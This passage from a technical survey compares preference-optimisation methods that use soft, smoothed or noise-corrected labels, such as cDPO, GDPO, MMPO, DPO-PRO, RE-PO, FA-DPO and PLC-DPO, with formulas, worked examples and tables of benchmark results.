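The constant γ sets how strongly a gap in scores affects the preference probability, and it was chosen by validation accuracy. For GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback, which run from 1 to 10, γ was 2.2 for a language model with 2 billion parameters, 1.1 for larger language models and 0.5 for reward models. A gap of three points therefore became a preference of 99.9%, 96% or 82%, respectively. These can't all be the true preference probability, so γ also sets how confident the trained model should be.

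They also used Reddit answers, scored by upvotes minus downvotes. One answer to a question about the *Terminator* films had 142 points and the other 140. At γ = 0.3, the preferred answer gets a label of 65%, the same as if the scores had been 3 and 1. A quarter of the pairs in the full dataset differ by 27 points or more, so their labels are practically hard.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models*, use a reward model to grade pairs of generated images. They first rescale all the scores to a range of length one, so no label can exceed σ(1), or 73%, however much better one image is.

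### A weight instead of a stopping point

Furuta and colleagues use the soft label differently from cDPO. They replace the probability of each answer with a weighted geometric average of both:

winner: π(y_1)^q · π(y_2)^(1−q)

loser: π(y_1)^(1−q) · π(y_2)^q

Here y_1 is the answer with the higher label, so q is at least 0.5. They make the same replacement in the reference model and ignore the constants that would make the averages proper probabilities. In the difference between the two log-probabilities, each answer's log-probability is multiplied by q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. The loss, which they call geometric DPO or GDPO, is therefore

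−log σ((2q − 1) m)

A hard label gives ordinary DPO, and a label of 0.5 gives a constant loss from which the model learns nothing. The table shows how strongly one pair pushes its margin upwards at labels of 0.55 and 0.95:

| Margin m | DPO | cDPO, q = 0.55 | GDPO, q = 0.55 | cDPO, q = 0.95 | GDPO, q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
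| 3 | 0.05 | −0.40 | 0.04 | −0.003 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | −0.45 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Training stops at | never | 0.20 | never | 2.94 | never |

At a margin of zero, where training begins, cDPO and GDPO have equal gradients. After that, cDPO pulls the margin towards the value that matches the label, and pulls harder the further away the margin is. GDPO gives a weak preference little weight throughout but never reverses direction, so even on a pair labelled 0.55 the margin grows without limit. At a margin of 10, this pair's gradient is more than 200 times as large as that of a pair labelled 0.95, because the small factor inside the sigmoid makes the loss flatten out later. Like focal loss, GDPO slows the growth of confidence and relies on early stopping to end it.

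Furuta and colleagues argue that cDPO wastes updates on pairs labelled close to 0.5, since it forces a balance between two equally good answers. But a margin of zero means that the odds between the answers are the same as in the reference model. If the answers are equally good, this is the correct optimum, and cDPO moves the margin back to zero when training on other pairs has shifted it.

GDPO's gradients are smaller than DPO's at the same β, so Furuta and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 0.3 on most datasets. At the start of training, pairs labelled above two thirds then produce larger gradients than under DPO with β = 0.1, and pairs labelled below two thirds produce smaller ones. They describe this as an implicit filter on the data.

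### Good predictions and worse text

For their experiments, Furuta and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on labels from the larger PaLM 2-L. They wanted more pairs with middling labels, so they built new ones by setting answers from existing datasets against answers from PaLM 2-L. They also made a planning dataset, Plasma Plan, in which each pair consists of two plans for an everyday goal such as seeing a film. One version of it, "Skewed", leaves out labels of 0.8 and above, and another, "Stairs", has more pairs with low labels than with high ones. DPO used the same labels rounded to 0 or 1. These are the win rates against answers from PaLM 2-L:

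| Data | Starting model | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.2% | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic, helpful | 62.6% | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic, harmless | 62.8% | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plasma Plan | 47.7% | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan, Skewed | 47.7% | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Plasma Plan, Stairs | 47.7% | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

GDPO beat DPO on every dataset, by 1.5 to 2.7 points. cDPO used the same graded labels as GDPO but did worse than DPO on every dataset except the summaries. The gap was widest on the Skewed data, where no label exceeds 0.8, so cDPO's target margins are at most 1.39.

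cDPO was nevertheless the best of the three at predicting preferences. All three methods ranked new pairs well if these came from the same sources as the training data. When the pairs included answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 61.6% and 66.3%. cDPO had the highest average accuracy, and GDPO also avoided part of DPO's drop.

Furuta and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between two objectives. An interpolated loss such as cDPO's fits the whole distribution of preferences, but the models generated answers by greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable token. In a simulation with 100 possible actions, the data had one peak among low-reward actions. cDPO learned the preferences accurately, but its most probable action had a low reward. DPO and GDPO moved probability to high-reward actions.

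The simulation also fits a simpler explanation. DPO and GDPO exaggerate reward differences, which has much the same effect as lowering β, so a smaller β might improve the text cDPO produces while keeping its predictions accurate. Furuta and colleagues tried several values of β for DPO and GDPO on Plasma Plan, but report no such comparison for cDPO.

They also tested an interpolated form of IPO, whose target for h shrinks with 2q − 1, and in this case interpolation improved the results. It scored 81.9% on the harmlessness data, compared with 80.4% for ordinary IPO, and 52.4% on the Skewed plans, compared with 47.6%. Their own geometric version of IPO scored higher than both, at 87.2% on the harmlessness data and 54.1% on the Skewed plans.

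PaLM 2-L supplied the training labels, wrote the opposing answers and judged the results, so any bias it has would favour models that learned its preferences closely. GDPO's lead was similar when GPT-4 wrote the opposing answers, but PaLM 2-L was still the judge. Each result comes from one training run, so small differences are uncertain even though they are consistent across datasets.

### Matching the quality gap

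Margin Matching Preference Optimization (MMPO) uses its soft labels in the same interpolated loss as cDPO. Because the label is σ(γ · gap), the best margin is γ times the quality gap. With GPT-4's scores and γ = 1.1, a pair that differs by one point has a target margin of 1.1, and one that differs by five has a target of 5.5. The soft labels that Wang and colleagues computed from preference strength work the same way, except that reward models estimate the gap.

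Kim, Seo and colleagues trained Gemma and Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback and on the Reddit data. These are the scores on MT-bench for Gemma with 7 billion parameters:

| Training | UltraFeedback | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.84 | 6.84 |
| DPO | 7.40 | 6.49 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 or 0.2 | 7.12 | not reported |
| DPO on the clearest pairs only | 7.07 | 7.08 |
| MMPO | 7.53 | 7.23 |

Here, a model trained with an interpolated loss wrote better text than one trained with DPO, contrary to what Furuta and colleagues' explanation would suggest. The range of the labels may account for the difference. MMPO's targets are close to 1 for pairs with a large gap, so these pairs can still change the model a lot, whereas the labels in the Skewed data were never high enough for this.

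On the Reddit data, ordinary DPO made the model worse than it was before preference training. Dropping every pair with a difference of five points or less, which removed 43% of the data, recovered about four fifths of MMPO's advantage over DPO. So most of the gain on this data came from reducing the influence of doubtful pairs, and the exact grades added less.

The advantage on UltraFeedback is less certain. When Kim, Seo and colleagues removed only the 6% of pairs with equal scores, DPO's result fell from 7.40 to 6.93, more than three times MMPO's lead. Tied pairs are unlikely to matter that much, so results probably vary between training runs by more than that lead. With the 2-billion-parameter model, the two methods scored almost the same on UltraFeedback, at 6.10 and 6.09. The team also chose the checkpoints by their MT-bench scores, which somewhat inflates all the results.

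MMPO also made the 7-billion-parameter model better at predicting preferences. The model scored 75.6 on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, compared with 73.0 when trained with DPO. On the part of the test drawn from older preference datasets, its expected calibration error was 9.7%, compared with 19.8% for DPO. A fixed smoothing rate, as in cDPO, might have achieved some of this improvement, since it also keeps the margins finite, but the paper reports only MT-bench scores for cDPO.

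The team also tested reward models by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. With a larger n, the chosen answer is more likely to have won because of an error in the reward model. With the 2-billion-parameter model, answers chosen by the ordinary reward model scored 5.15 on MT-bench at n = 16, against 5.07 for MMPO. At n = 256, the scores were 5.16 and 5.28. This suggests that graded labels reduce overoptimisation, although the differences are small.

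### Planning for a wrong grade

The grades can themselves be wrong. Kim, Verma and colleagues' method, DPO-PRO, trains on the worst preference probability p close to the stated one. It considers every p for which

(p − q)² ≤ ρ q(1 − q)

where ρ sets how far the probability may move. The worst case always contradicts the model. If the model currently prefers the first answer, DPO-PRO lowers the label by √(ρq(1 − q)), and if it prefers the second, DPO-PRO raises the label by the same amount, in both cases stopping at 0 or 1. No search is necessary, so the method costs almost nothing extra.

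Unless the label reaches 0 or 1, this is the same as adding a penalty to the soft-label loss:

√(ρ q(1 − q)) · |m|

The penalty grows with the size of the margin in either direction and is largest for labels near 0.5. It changes the best margins as follows:

| Soft label q | Best margin, no penalty | ρ = 0.008 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.59 | 2.00 |
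| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

At ρ = 0.1, a label of 0.55 is too close to a tie to count as a preference, so the best policy keeps the reference model's odds between the two answers. GDPO would instead move the policy slowly towards the first answer.

A hard label gets no penalty, since q(1 − q) is zero. DPO-PRO therefore offers no protection on pairs with a single human label, where overconfidence is most likely. Kim, Verma and colleagues suggest smoothing hard labels first. At ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the label for a pair that the model already ranks correctly would be about 0.81, which gives the same loss as cDPO with a flip rate of 0.19.

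They tested the method on UltraFeedback, with preference probabilities from a reward model as the truth. To add noise, they mixed each probability with its reverse at a flip rate of 30% or 60%. Dr. DPO is an earlier method that guards against changes in the whole dataset. The table shows win rates against the preferred answers in the data, first according to the reward model and then according to GPT-4o-mini:

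| Method | Reward model, no flips | 30% | 60% | GPT-4o-mini, no flips | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

Kim, Verma and colleagues write that DPO-PRO had the highest reward-model scores at every noise level, but DPO and Dr. DPO both scored higher at 30% noise. DPO-PRO's advantage was clearest at 60%, where a true preference of 90% becomes a label of 42%, so the labels mostly favor the wrong response. A method that learns less from such labels will do better without identifying or correcting any errors.

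In a second test, Llama 3 wrote rules for deciding which mothers should get calls from a health programme in India. Without added noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. At a flip rate of 30%, DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. Noise should not improve a method so much, which suggests that the evaluation was unreliable.

### Disagreement is not always error

A label near 0.5, which these methods treat as a weak signal, can have several causes. If six of ten raters prefer a short answer and four a long one, the label is 0.6 whether the four were careless or prefer more detail. Kim, Verma and colleagues count human subjectivity as a source of noise, along with inconsistent judgements. Furuta and colleagues point out that middling labels can be informative, because they often arise when both answers are good.

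A label of 0.5 can mean either that ten raters all found two answers equally good or that five strongly preferred each one, though the choice matters to the raters only in the second case. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* gives ties their own probability instead of treating them as half a win. In translation and summarisation, adding tied pairs to the training data made plain DPO worse but did not harm the versions that model ties explicitly.

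*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that soft labels can preserve valid disagreement, which a majority vote would erase. However, a model trained on those labels may not preserve it. Suppose 60% of users want short answers and 40% want long ones, and the reference model writes both equally often. With a label of 0.6, the best margin is 0.41. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a short answer by about 58, so the model writes short answers 98% of the time.

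At β = 1, the model would write short answers 60% of the time, which matches the votes. But its choice would not depend on the user, so only 52% of users would get the kind of answer they prefer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always writing short answers would raise this to 60%. Doing better would require information about the user, which averaging removes from the labels.

Averages can also be inconsistent even when every person is consistent. If three equally large groups rank three answers as A, B, C, as B, C, A, and as C, A, B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce these majority preferences, and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward, as it would if everyone were indifferent. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* suggests combining such judgements with voting rules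 from social choice theory, though many of these need fuller rankings than a single choice between two answers.

The result also depends on who the raters are. If most of a system's users prefer long answers but most of its raters don't, the label of 0.6 favours the wrong answer for those users, even if every rater chose carefully. *TPO* (2026) treats such differences between groups as a separate risk from noisy preferences, and criticises earlier robust versions of DPO for not covering these two risks and changes in the prompts together.

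## Estimating which preference labels are unreliable

When a pair has only one label and no outside grade, the main evidence about that label's reliability is how well it agrees with the other labels. A model trained on many comparisons predicts a label for each pair, and a label that contradicts a confident prediction may be a mistake. Several methods use these predictions to decide how much to soften each label or whether to reverse it.

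### Mislabelled and uncertain pairs

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, distinguish two kinds of noise. In a mislabelled dataset, each label flips with probability ε. In an uncertain one, the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model with all reward differences divided by a constant ω:

P(first answer wins) = σ((r_1 − r_2) / ω)

Without noise, the better answer wins 99.97% of the time in a clear pair with a reward difference of 8, and 73% of the time in a close pair with a difference of 1. Flips at ε = 0.2 lower these figures to 80% and 64%, while uncertainty at ω = 3 lowers them to 94% and 58%. Flips therefore lower the win rate more for clear pairs, and uncertainty lowers it more for close ones. They also need different remedies, because reversing the label corrects a mislabelled pair but leaves a toss-up as uncertain as before.

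Im and Li then ask how often a model trained with an ordinary loss, such as DPO or IPO, ranks new pairs wrongly. In their simplified setting, each prompt is a vector of d features and has one of two single-token answers. The prompts for each answer cluster around their own direction, and γ measures how tight the clusters are. Suppose that the directions are far enough apart and that, with N training examples,

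ε ≤ 1/2 − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) )

Then, with high probability, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

where c is a constant. With 4,096 features and γ = 0.25, the exponential is about 10⁻¹⁰. At the start of training, all margins are zero and every pair pushes equally hard, so random flips shrink the average push by a factor of 1 − 2ε without changing its direction. The number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), the same dependence on ε as in the error bound for rDPO.

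The guarantee applies only while the training loss is within a constant factor of its starting value, before the model memorises individual labels. It covers both kinds of noise because an uncertain dataset affects the ranking in nearly the same way as a mislabelled one with a matching flip rate.

To test the theory, Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on sets of statements from Anthropic with up to half the labels flipped. For statements about acausal trade (cooperation between agents that cannot communicate), the average features of the two classes were 18.3 apart. For statements about removing safety precautions, they were 5.1 apart, and accuracy began to fall steadily at a lower flip rate. Im and Li suggest measuring this separation before training and using a noise-aware loss only if it is low, but they did not analyse such losses.

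### Smoothing according to past agreement

Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, let the flip rate ε in the cDPO loss vary with the model's confidence. The gradient from a hard label is right on average but varies from one label to the next. A target of one half removes this variation, but also all the information in the label. If the first answer wins with probability q, the ε that minimises the expected squared error of the gradient is 2q(1 − q), or 0.32 at q = 0.8. Under another measure of error, it is the smaller of q and 1 − q, or 0.2. The second value gave a lower average test loss in a logistic regression, so they designed their algorithm to target it.

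Since q is unknown for a pair with one label, their method, Confidence Aware Label Smoothing (CALS), pools pairs on which the model is about equally confident. Each bin k has its own flip rate, which the algorithm updates after every batch:

ε_k = (ε_0 N_k + disagreements in bin k) / (N_k + pairs in bin k)

A disagreement is a pair whose label contradicts the model's prediction, ε_0 is a starting value, and N_k sets the weight of ε_0. If ε_0 = 0.1, N_k = 100 and the model's predictions have contradicted 50 of 200 labels in a bin, ε_k is 60/300, or 0.2. The update adds almost no computation because training already produces the predictions.

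During the first pass through the data, the model predicts each label before training on it, so comparing its predictions with the labels is a fair test of its confidence. On later passes, labels it had memorised would count as agreements, and the smoothing would weaken.

CALS limits the model's confidence but does not correct label noise. Huang, Sharma and Mao prove that, for a pair on which 80% of labels favour one answer, the best prediction under CALS is 68%. If flipped labels have lowered a true preference of 80% to 74%, CALS lowers it further, to 62%, whereas cDPO set to the true flip rate lowers it to 69%. However, CALS can't reverse a label, because a label that contradicts the model still pushes the margin in the labelled direction as long as ε_k is below one half.

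They trained Zephyr-7B and Starchat2-15B on UltraFeedback and Orca data without adding any label flips. GPT-4 and a reward model both rated responses from the CALS-trained models above those from models trained using DPO with a fixed smoothing rate. For Zephyr-7B, this held at all three starting values of ε tested. Fixed smoothing was the only baseline, so the experiment doesn't show how CALS compares with noise correction.

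### Dynamic labels where data are thin

Even a correct labelling process can produce misleading labels by chance. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) considers three answers with true rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and a starting model that gives the best one a probability of 58%. If the data compare the best answer with another only once, the best answer has a 27% chance of losing. If it loses, DPO lowers its probability to 33%, the minimum possible in the paper's restricted model. The paper's dynamic labels resemble Iterative Data Smoothing, but they are meant to keep the starting model's preference where data are scarce, not to make the answers equal.

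Take two answers that account for a share μ of all comparisons. Let q be the share of those comparisons that the first answer won, and p the model's current probability for that preference. Each training step changes the gap d between the two scores by an amount proportional to

μ [(2q − 1) l − (p − (1 − q))]

where l is the dynamic label, which starts at 1. With l = 1 the bracket equals q − p, as in ordinary training. The bracket is zero when the label equals

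l̄ = (p − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

so the algorithm moves the label towards this value at a fixed rate η:

l ← (1 − η) l + η l̄

For a pair with a single comparison, q is 1 and l̄ is the model's prediction p, so the update is the same as in Iterative Data Smoothing.

Gap and label change together until the bracket is zero. In the limit of small steps with learning rate λ, this happens when

d − d_0 = (λμ/η)(q − p)

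where d_0 is the starting gap. Suppose the model starts with a preference of 30% but the first answer won 80% of its comparisons. The final preference is 31% if λμ/η is 0.1, 39% if it is 1, 65% if it is 10 and 78% if it is 100. Rarely compared answers therefore stay near the starting model's preference, while frequently compared ones approach the data.

Rashidinejad and Tian combine this rule with a new loss, POWER, which has no reference model, divides log-probabilities by answer length and adds a term that makes the preferred answers more likely. They trained versions of Llama-3-8B without adding noise. For the "instruct" models, a reward model ranked answers that the model itself had written. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo, adjusted for length:

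| Data and starting model | DPO | cDPO | ROPO | POWER | POWER with dynamic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, base | 18.5% | 19.1% | 21.2% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| HelpSteer2, instruct | 40.9% | 42.3% | 41.0% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| UltraFeedback, base | 22.5% | 21.1% | 22.9% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| UltraFeedback, instruct | 44.2% | 45.0% | 45.6% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

Dynamic labels added 2.0 to 3.6 points to POWER, and 1.3 to 3.5 points on Arena-Hard. The theory is less well supported for language models than for the three-answer case. Nearly every pair in language-model preference data occurs only once, so "thin data" presumably must mean that a pair has little in common with the others.

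### The probability that one label is right

RE-PO, the method of Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimates directly whether a label is correct. It treats correctness as a hidden variable and uses expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between estimating hidden variables and refitting the model. Each annotator k has a flip rate ε_k, and p is the model's probability for the labelled order. For every batch, the algorithm does the following:

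1. Compute the probability that each label is right, w = (1 − ε_k)p / [(1 − ε_k)p + ε_k(1 − p)].
2. Update the model on the loss −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p).
3. Move each annotator's reliability, 1 − ε_k, a tenth of the way towards the average w of that annotator's labels in the batch.

Suppose the flip rate is 0.1 and the model gives the labelled order a probability of 5%. The label can have come about in two ways. Either the order is right and the label did not flip (0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045), or the order is wrong and the label flipped (0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095). The label is therefore right with probability 0.045/0.140, or about 0.32. The next table gives the same calculation for other predictions, along with the strength of the push towards the labelled order:

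| Model's probability for the label | Probability that the label is right | Push, DPO | Push, cDPO | Push, RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 |

The push under RE-PO is w − p. When the flip rate is below one half, w is always larger than p, so the loss can't reverse the direction of training, although Cao and colleagues write that it does for a noisy label, where w is near zero. RE-PO reduces the effect of a suspicious label, and the model can learn the opposite order only from other pairs.

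With the DPO loss, this push is exactly the gradient of the likelihood loss that accounts for flipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues derived this loss, known as the forward correction, but did not test it. RE-PO adds a way to learn the flip rate, separately for each annotator if the data identify them.

The figure of 0.32 is reliable only if the model's 5% prediction is well calibrated. If the model is overconfident and a calibrated prediction would be 30%, the label is right with probability 0.79, yet it influences training less than a third as much as it would under DPO. The model's confident errors can therefore persist, because the correct labels that would fix them have less influence.

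Cao and colleagues acknowledge that RE-PO might fail if the starting model is badly misaligned, so they start from instruction-tuned models. With the DPO loss, though, every pair begins at p = 0.5 regardless of the starting model, so w is 0.9 for every label and the first step is the same as in cDPO. Labels get different weights only later, based on what the model has learned from other pairs. If most annotators favour long answers even when a short one is better, the model will learn to prefer length and then give little weight to the labels of the careful minority. An annotator's estimated reliability measures agreement with the model, which depends on the annotator's taste as well as care.

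Memorisation causes the opposite failure. A model that has fitted every label gives each of them a high probability, so the estimated flip rate falls towards zero and RE-PO reduces to ordinary DPO.

Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model is perfectly calibrated. In a test with added flips, the estimates for a small model tracked the true values closely, with GPT-4o's labels as the truth. They also trained larger models on UltraFeedback prompts without adding noise, treating all the labels as one annotator's. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where SimPO and CPO are variants of DPO without a reference model:

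| Loss | Mistral-7B, ordinary | Smoothed | RE-PO | Llama-3-8B, ordinary | Smoothed | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 29.7% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.1% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 29.7% | 32.9% | 43.6% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 26.5% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 28.5% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 35.3% | 40.1% |

RE-PO beat the ordinary loss in all eight cases and label smoothing in six. rDPO reached 28.1% with Mistral and 37.3% with Llama, slightly below plain DPO.

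The largest gain, seven points for DPO with Mistral, depends on the settings. With a starting reliability of 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 instead of 0.9, the score was about 31%, and changing the speed of the reliability updates gave scores between 30.1% and 33.4%. All these scores are still above DPO's 28.5%.

RE-PO's gain for IPO may come from a change in the loss rather than from handling noise. RE-PO needs a probability, and for IPO it uses σ(2h/τ), which turns the squared loss into a logistic one and removes the finite target that distinguishes IPO from DPO.

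Cao and colleagues also used MultiPref, which has labels from 227 identified people who disagree on some of them. Compared with plain DPO, the win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. The gain holds on natural human noise, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of separate reliabilities from that of forward correction itself.

### A flip rate for each pair

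An annotator's average error rate says little about which pairs are hard to judge. *When Human Preferences Flip* proposes Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), which gives every pair its own flip rate:

ε_x = σ(a · features + b)

The features are the averages and absolute differences of the two answers' lengths, log-probabilities and DPO rewards. A small logistic regression learns the weights a and the constant b. Swapping the two answers leaves all the features unchanged, so the regression's estimate of how error-prone a pair is can't depend on which answer the annotator chose.

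The loss is again forward correction, with ε_x as the flip rate. At ε_x = 0.1 and p = 0.05, the push is 0.27, as in RE-PO. Unlike a typical annotator's flip rate, ε_x can exceed one half for some pairs, which makes the push negative. At ε_x = 0.9 and p = 0.5, for example, the push is −0.40, so the model learns the opposite of the label.

This makes a bad estimate more dangerous, and we can't always detect a bad estimate from the labels alone. A model that gives the labelled order a probability of 95% and assumes a flip rate of 0.1 predicts that label with probability 86%, as does a model that gives the order 5% and assumes a flip rate of 0.9. *When Human Preferences Flip* proves that training recovers the clean optimum if the flip rates are right, and that the flip rates converge if the preference model is right, but neither is right when training starts.

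The safeguard is a warm-up, as with negative smoothing. The algorithm first fits the flip model using the early policy, which has not yet memorised errors, and then alternates between training the two models. With 20% of labels flipped in HH Golden, a version of Anthropic's data with large differences between the answers, warm-up raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%, depending on how often training switched between the models.

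The main experiment trained Pythia-1B, a small language model. The table shows how often it ranked clean UltraFeedback test pairs correctly, and how often a judge preferred its answers to those of the starting model:

| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | 20% | 40% | Win rate, no added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% | 67.0% | 56.4% | 64.4% |
| cDPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% | 66.7% | 66.1% | 67.1% |
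| rDPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% | 65.6% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| ROPO | 70.8% | 58.9% | 54.1% | 66.8% | 65.6% | 67.3% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 66.9% | 66.9% | 69.8% |

FA-DPO's accuracy hardly fell, while every other method's dropped close to chance. On HH Golden with 40% of the labels flipped, FA-DPO's win rate was 78.6%, compared with 54.1% for rDPO and 26.9% for DPO. For Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, its win rate was 59.0%, compared with 45.0% for the best alternative.

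However, the artificial noise suited the method. The flips came from a logistic model on features of the same kind as FA-DPO's, and every pair whose flip probability exceeded 0.8 was reversed. This reversed whole groups of similar pairs together, which is why a uniform correction failed. Even with only the length features, FA-DPO's estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true flip probabilities in these tests, but real mistakes may not follow such a simple pattern.

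Without artificially flipped labels, FA-DPO ranked UltraFeedback pairs 2.3 points more accurately than the best alternative, but its win rate was no better than DPO's. On HH Golden, it led by less than half a point on both measures. These results are weak evidence that it helps with natural label noise, at least for the quality of the generated text.

### Flipped pairs and ties

Forward correction has no separate category for two equally good answers. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, divide each pair's weight among three possibilities: the label is clean, it is flipped, or the pair is a tie. Their evidence is the margin m compared with the running mean and standard deviation of recent margins:

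z = (m − mean) / standard deviation

The three weights are proportional to

clean: π_c · exp(z/τ_1)

flipped: π_f · exp(−z/τ_1)

tie: π_t · exp(−|z|/τ_2)

where the π values are starting weights and τ_1 and τ_2 set how sharply the weights respond to z. The clean part of the loss is ordinary DPO, the flipped part is DPO with the answers reversed, and the tie part, log(1 + exp|m|), pulls the margin towards zero. With equal starting weights, a tie can never get more than a third of the total, so it becomes the leading explanation only if π_t is larger than the others.

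Because PLC-DPO can reverse a label outright, a confidently wrong model could do more harm than in RE-PO. To limit this risk, Cho and colleagues start training with plain DPO, then increase the correction only up to a set maximum. They also adjust its strength for each pair according to how clearly one of the three explanations dominates. When all three explanations have equal weight, the pair gets the ordinary DPO loss.

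Measuring the margin against the average can also make the method find apparent flips in clean data, because even clean data has pairs with below-average margins. For example, if the average margin is 3 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 1 has z = −2. With equal starting weights and τ_1 = τ_2 = 1, its weight for "flipped" is 96%, although the model gives the labelled order a probability of 73%.

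ROPO (2024) is more cautious. Cao and colleagues describe it as combining a noise-tolerant loss with repeated filtering that downweights or discards highly uncertain pairs, without an outside teacher. Cho and colleagues object that filtering wastes pairs that would be useful if their labels were reversed. But mistakenly discarding a correctly labeled pair only loses one example, while reversing its label trains the model on a false preference.

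Their main comparison used UltraFeedback without added flips, so it tests the methods on whatever noise the data already contain. The table averages the win rates against plain DPO over seven sets of prompts, with 50% meaning no improvement:

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Phi-2 (2.7B) | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 46.3% | 46.4% | 45.5% |
| RE-PO | 53.4% | 51.3% | 44.0% |
| ROPO | 51.3% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
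| PLC-DPO | 54.2% | 59.4% | 63.3% |

PLC-DPO and ROPO improved on DPO for all three models. Over a wider set of 57 combinations of data, model and test, PLC-DPO averaged 60.5%, against 55.5% for the next-best method. RE-PO did worse than DPO on six of the seven prompt sets with Qwen2.5-7B, whereas Cao and colleagues report consistent gains. RE-PO is sensitive to its settings, which may explain part of the difference. cDPO averaged below 50% for every model.
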